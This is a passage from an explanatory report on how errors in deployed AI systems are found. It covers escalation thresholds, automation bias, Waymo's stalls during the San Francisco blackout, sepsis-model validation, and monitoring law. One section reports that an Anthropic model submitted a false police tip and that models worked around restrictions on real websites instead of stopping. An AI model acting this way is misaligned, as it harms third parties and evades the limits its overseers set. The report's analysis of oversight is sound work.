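| A serious mistake in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases | An exact verifier if one exists, otherwise about 3,000 or more random labels | Mistakes outside the verifier's specification |
| A bad update | Both versions on the same cases, with labels where they differ | Mistakes that both versions make |

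## What can people, incident reports and regulation see that the system cannot?

An audit sample costs money, and somebody has to decide to draw one. Operators also learn about errors in less planned ways, such as when a system passes a hard case to a person, an outside hospital tests a model on its own patients, someone complains, or a law requires a company to file a report. All of these can provide information that the system lacks, but only if somebody can notice the problem.

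### When should a system pass a case to a person?

A system abstains when it declines to decide a case, and it escalates when it hands that case to a person. The usual rule for when to do so comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer who published it in 1970. Let p be the model's probability that its best answer is right, C the cost of a mistake and c the cost of asking a person. Escalation is worthwhile if

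(1 − p) · C > c, which means p < 1 − c/C

If a mistake costs €500 and a review costs €20, the system should escalate every case in which it is less than 96% sure. Reviewers make mistakes too. If they get a share h of these cases wrong, the condition becomes

(1 − p) · C > c + h · C

With h = 3%, the threshold falls to 93%, because accepting a model answer that is 94% likely to be correct is now better than paying €20 for one that is 97% likely to be correct.

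The rule depends on the accuracy of p, which the model itself produces. If the model assigns 99% probability to a wrong answer, no person sees the case. An out-of-distribution score can also send cases to a person, but only when the input looks unusual. Retraining on the reviewers' answers doesn't fix this, because they label only cases where the model's confidence was already low. Finding high-confidence mistakes requires something like a random audit sample.

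### Reviewers who go along with the machine

Escalation also assumes that the reviewer will form an independent judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when the evidence in front of one's eyes points the other way. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

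| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half right after a wrong suggestion. The researchers planted the wrong suggestions, so the figures show how strongly a suggestion can influence a reader, not how often readers are misled in a clinic.

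One remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the system's, at least for a random share of cases. Another is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers miss. Airport scanners do this by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays of real luggage. If reviewers miss 12 of 40 planted errors, they probably miss about 30% of real errors of the same kind.

Neither remedy gives the reviewer information that the model lacks. To get such information, a loan officer has to phone the applicant's employer or read the local news.

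### When every car asks at once

The usual way of calculating how many reviewers an operator needs can go badly wrong, because it assumes that requests are independent. Suppose that a company runs 1,000 driverless taxis and that each sends a remote assistant one request an hour on average. An answer takes a minute, so 20 assistants can handle 1,200 requests an hour. If the requests are independent, the hourly total has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 32. It would almost never exceed 1,200, so 20 assistants would seem more than enough.

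Now an event affects the whole city, and every moving car sends three requests an hour. The assistants fall behind, and cars stand still while they wait for an answer. The queue stops growing once only 400 cars are moving, because they send the 1,200 requests an hour that the assistants can handle. The other 600 are stationary, and each waits half an hour. Doubling the staff would reduce this to 200 stationary cars and a five-minute wait.

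Chow's rule assumes a fixed cost of asking, but that cost rises when requests queue. If a long wait in traffic raises c from €20 to €200, the threshold in the example above drops from 96% to 60%. A system that keeps its usual threshold during an emergency therefore asks for help far too often when help is scarcest.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post, the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person for confirmation before they cross. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests spiked and created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was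 smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

According to a filing by Waymo (2026) with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the first traffic signals went dark around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose far above normal, and some cars stood at dark intersections until an assistant answered. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended rides and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

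Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, counting those in which a car, by the commission's definition, could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it doesn't measure how many cars got stuck at dark signals. (SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars.)

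How much of the problem lay in the driving software is debatable. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert, calling it an "operational management failure". The cars did what their designers intended, but there was not enough support for them. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause escalating delays, longer than a staff shortage would explain. Smith calls this speculation, but it fits photographs of some robotaxis blocking others. If an assistant first answers a request from a car at the back of a jam, the cars ahead still block it.

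Smith also objects to the way a self-driving car waits. If it pauses in a live traffic lane, as no human driver would, the supposedly safe option is itself a hazard. A program that reads invoices can abstain with little harm because an invoice can wait a few days, but a car stopped in traffic is in the way of other vehicles.

### What the city could see

Waymo's records show when each car stopped, but not who was stuck behind it. The city supplied that information in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and for the police, the fire department and the emergency managers.

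An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and came upon a disabled Waymo car. Staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At a fire near Grant Avenue, a Waymo car blocked a second fire crew, and a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city had first told the companies to keep their cars out of the area. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move a car before other crews could get in. In all, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. The surge had overwhelmed both the remote assistants and the hotline for reporting the problems it caused, and the mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

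Waymo told the commission that it knew of two cases in which first responders had moved one of its cars by hand, but the city's records show at least four.

The city's records were also far from complete. It identified 42 separate incidents from calls and staff reports, but stresses that this is a heavy undercount because bus drivers and firefighters had more urgent work than filing reports. The count amounts to about one incident for every 38 of Waymo's stops, although many of those stops were harmless and one incident could involve several cars. Even so, the reports were useful as a signal of change, since the city had counted only six incidents on the previous Saturday.

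Two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of what both have missed. Ecologists use the method to count animals. Suppose that residents report 60 stalled cars, bus drivers report 20, and 5 cars are on both lists. The residents then caught 5 of the bus drivers' 20, or a quarter. If they caught a quarter of all stalled cars, the total is

60 · 20 / 5 = 240

This requires the two groups to notice cars independently. If both mostly notice cars on busy streets, the lists overlap more and the estimate comes out too low.

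### What changed afterwards

Waymo says it now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals, so that staff can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars context and reduces requests. The alert helps because one request about a dark signal is routine, and only a count across the fleet shows that hundreds of requests have the same cause. The marker is a simple form of outside information, because a car at one intersection can't tell whether the rest of the district has power.

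Waymo maintained that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address in its rulemaking. The city asked for compulsory emergency plans, joint exercises, and data on the number, length and location of stops. Waymo had voluntarily disclosed the total but treats the details as confidential. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives apologised for the disruption but, according to SFCTA, declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators the company has relative to its fleet size. Without that ratio, nobody outside the company can calculate how large a surge its staff could handle.

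California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the regulator responsible for road safety, had known even less. Cars frequently got stuck, but the department learned of these cases only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Its only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke a company's permit, which it had rarely done.

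California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises new rules that require autonomous vehicle companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can declare a zone off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. The DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours without banning it. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that since July 1, 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and that the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours.

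Companies must also report every "immobilization", including how long it lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. A stop counts only if the car can't continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. Of the 1,593 stops during the blackout, this definition would cover at most the 63 or so that ended with a manual retrieval. A car that blocks an intersection for 25 minutes, gets its answer and drives away would not appear in these reports.

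In August 2026 the CPUC's staff approved Waymo's expansion to more of California. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the blackout as an example of how stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the staff checked only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements, and left the cars' safety on the road to the DMV. The staff had asked Waymo for more information about major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams and procedures.

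Waymo cars later added to gridlock on July 4, and the mayor then called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, the company paused service in San Francisco when several cars could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). A marker for blackouts does not help the cars handle flooding.

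That same month the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In the latest such incident, three cars entered a closure on Highway 101, and nobody was hurt. The cars went ahead where they should have stopped, which is the opposite of the blackout problem. A company that makes its cars more decisive to keep traffic moving also needs to count the times they wrongly go ahead, and it can't get that count from a log of requests for help.

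### A hospital tests the vendor's claims

People with no stake in a model can also provide an outside view by testing it on their own cases. The best-known example is Epic's model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters. Epic, whose software manages patient records at hundreds of American hospitals, had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

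Wong and colleagues checked this at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The model's AUROC was 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts would have been for patients who had it.

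Part of the gap may come from how each side decided who had sepsis and when it began, and a single hospital doesn't represent all of them. But a later study at the same university points to a problem that other hospitals could share. Kamran and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), counted only the predictions that the model made before certain points in a patient's stay:

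| Predictions counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis | 0.47 |

Until doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as giving antibiotics or ordering a blood culture, the model did no better than guessing. Much of its apparent skill seems to have come from the doctors' actions, which were in the records it used. A hospital that judged the model by whether its alerts went to patients with sepsis would have given it credit for diagnoses that the staff had already begun to make.

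In 2022, Epic revised the model, changing its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use. Local training should make the model fit each hospital's patients better, but it also makes a test in Michigan weaker evidence of how the version in Ohio performs, so each hospital has more checking to do.

These results are old, and newer models may do much better. The error became visible because someone outside the company had the scores and outcomes, as hundreds of hospitals did, and also had permission to publish.

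### A false tip to the police

People affected by a system are sometimes the only ones who know that it has gone wrong, as with the ambulance crew. But they can report the harm only if they recognise it and know whom to tell. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. Anthropic found and reported the incident only about two months later, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

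Anthropic described this case and others in October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

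In July, the police had the tip about a murder, but a department that receives such a strange message has little reason to suspect that an AI company's model sent it. Anthropic could have traced what its model had done, but had not yet noticed. The recipient correctly marked the tip as spam, but this did not alert Anthropic. If the tip had carried a standard identifier for AI agents' submissions, the recipient could have reported it to Anthropic the same day, provided that the agent or its user hadn't removed the identifier.

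Many harms don't even reach this stage. A loan applicant who is wrongly refused has no way to know that the refusal was a mistake. If a model slightly understates the risk for a whole group of patients, no single patient's case looks like an error. Complaints are much better at revealing harm that is sudden, visible and easy to blame on someone than harm that is spread thinly over thousands of people.

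### What practitioners say is missing

These difficulties are common, judging by *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report lists problems that practitioners raised. It doesn't measure how often each one occurs, and much of it concerns generative AI, but it is a good guide to what people who do this work find difficult.

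Participants wanted to know how to tell when drift has made a model stale, and they lacked agreed baselines and thresholds for action. Both problems stem from a shortage of labels. Participants also mentioned a subtler kind of drift, in which users change their behaviour as they get used to a system. Rao and colleagues list research on such feedback loops between people and AI among the gaps, and one participant called them something "we're not thinking about enough".

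Incident reporting for machine learning systems is immature. Participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Each existing database uses its own criteria, and the incidents it contains depend heavily on what journalists cover. Companies have few incentives to report and some reasons not to, such as legal exposure and trade secrets. Sharing logs can also breach users' privacy. Aviation and medicine have decades of experience with confidential reporting, but airline staff agree on what a near miss is, and machine learning has no such shared definition.

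Asking users directly has its own bias. One participant expected only unhappy people to answer pop-up surveys. Several participants said the cost of thorough monitoring was a barrier, and some described waiting months for approval to study real users. Others doubted they could hire people who would know what to look for. How often to monitor and how to combine automatic checks with human ones are still open questions, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings.

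The lack of standard methods is an obstacle, but it can also serve as an excuse. A hospital can still have two doctors label 500 random cases without a national standard, if it has the doctors' time and an administrator willing to hear a bad result.

### What the law requires

If companies have weak incentives to look for errors, legislators can require them to. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to naming the closed loop. Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan. The data may come from the organisations that use the system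 or from other sources.

Credit scoring counts as high-risk, so both articles would apply to a European lender that retrains its model every month. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, postpones the duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Neither article specifies how many labels are enough or requires any to come from random cases. The lender could write a careful monitoring plan that covers only the applicants it approved. Whether a regulator would accept that plan may depend on whether the regulator thinks to ask about the applicants the lender rejected.

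In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has encouraged monitoring of medical AI more than it has required it. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers plan how to track a device's performance after release, and in September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure that performance in real use. The FDA can make monitoring a condition for particular devices, but the general legal duty is narrower. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions in which a device may have played a part. This works when the failure is obvious, as when a pump stops. But when a sepsis model gives a low score to a patient who later dies, the software has run exactly as designed, and somebody has to suspect the score before there is anything to report.

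California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office must also give the public a way to report these incidents. They include death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

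The false tip in Philadelphia would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt. For an incident that does qualify, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers it, so a company that took two months to notice could still file its report on time.
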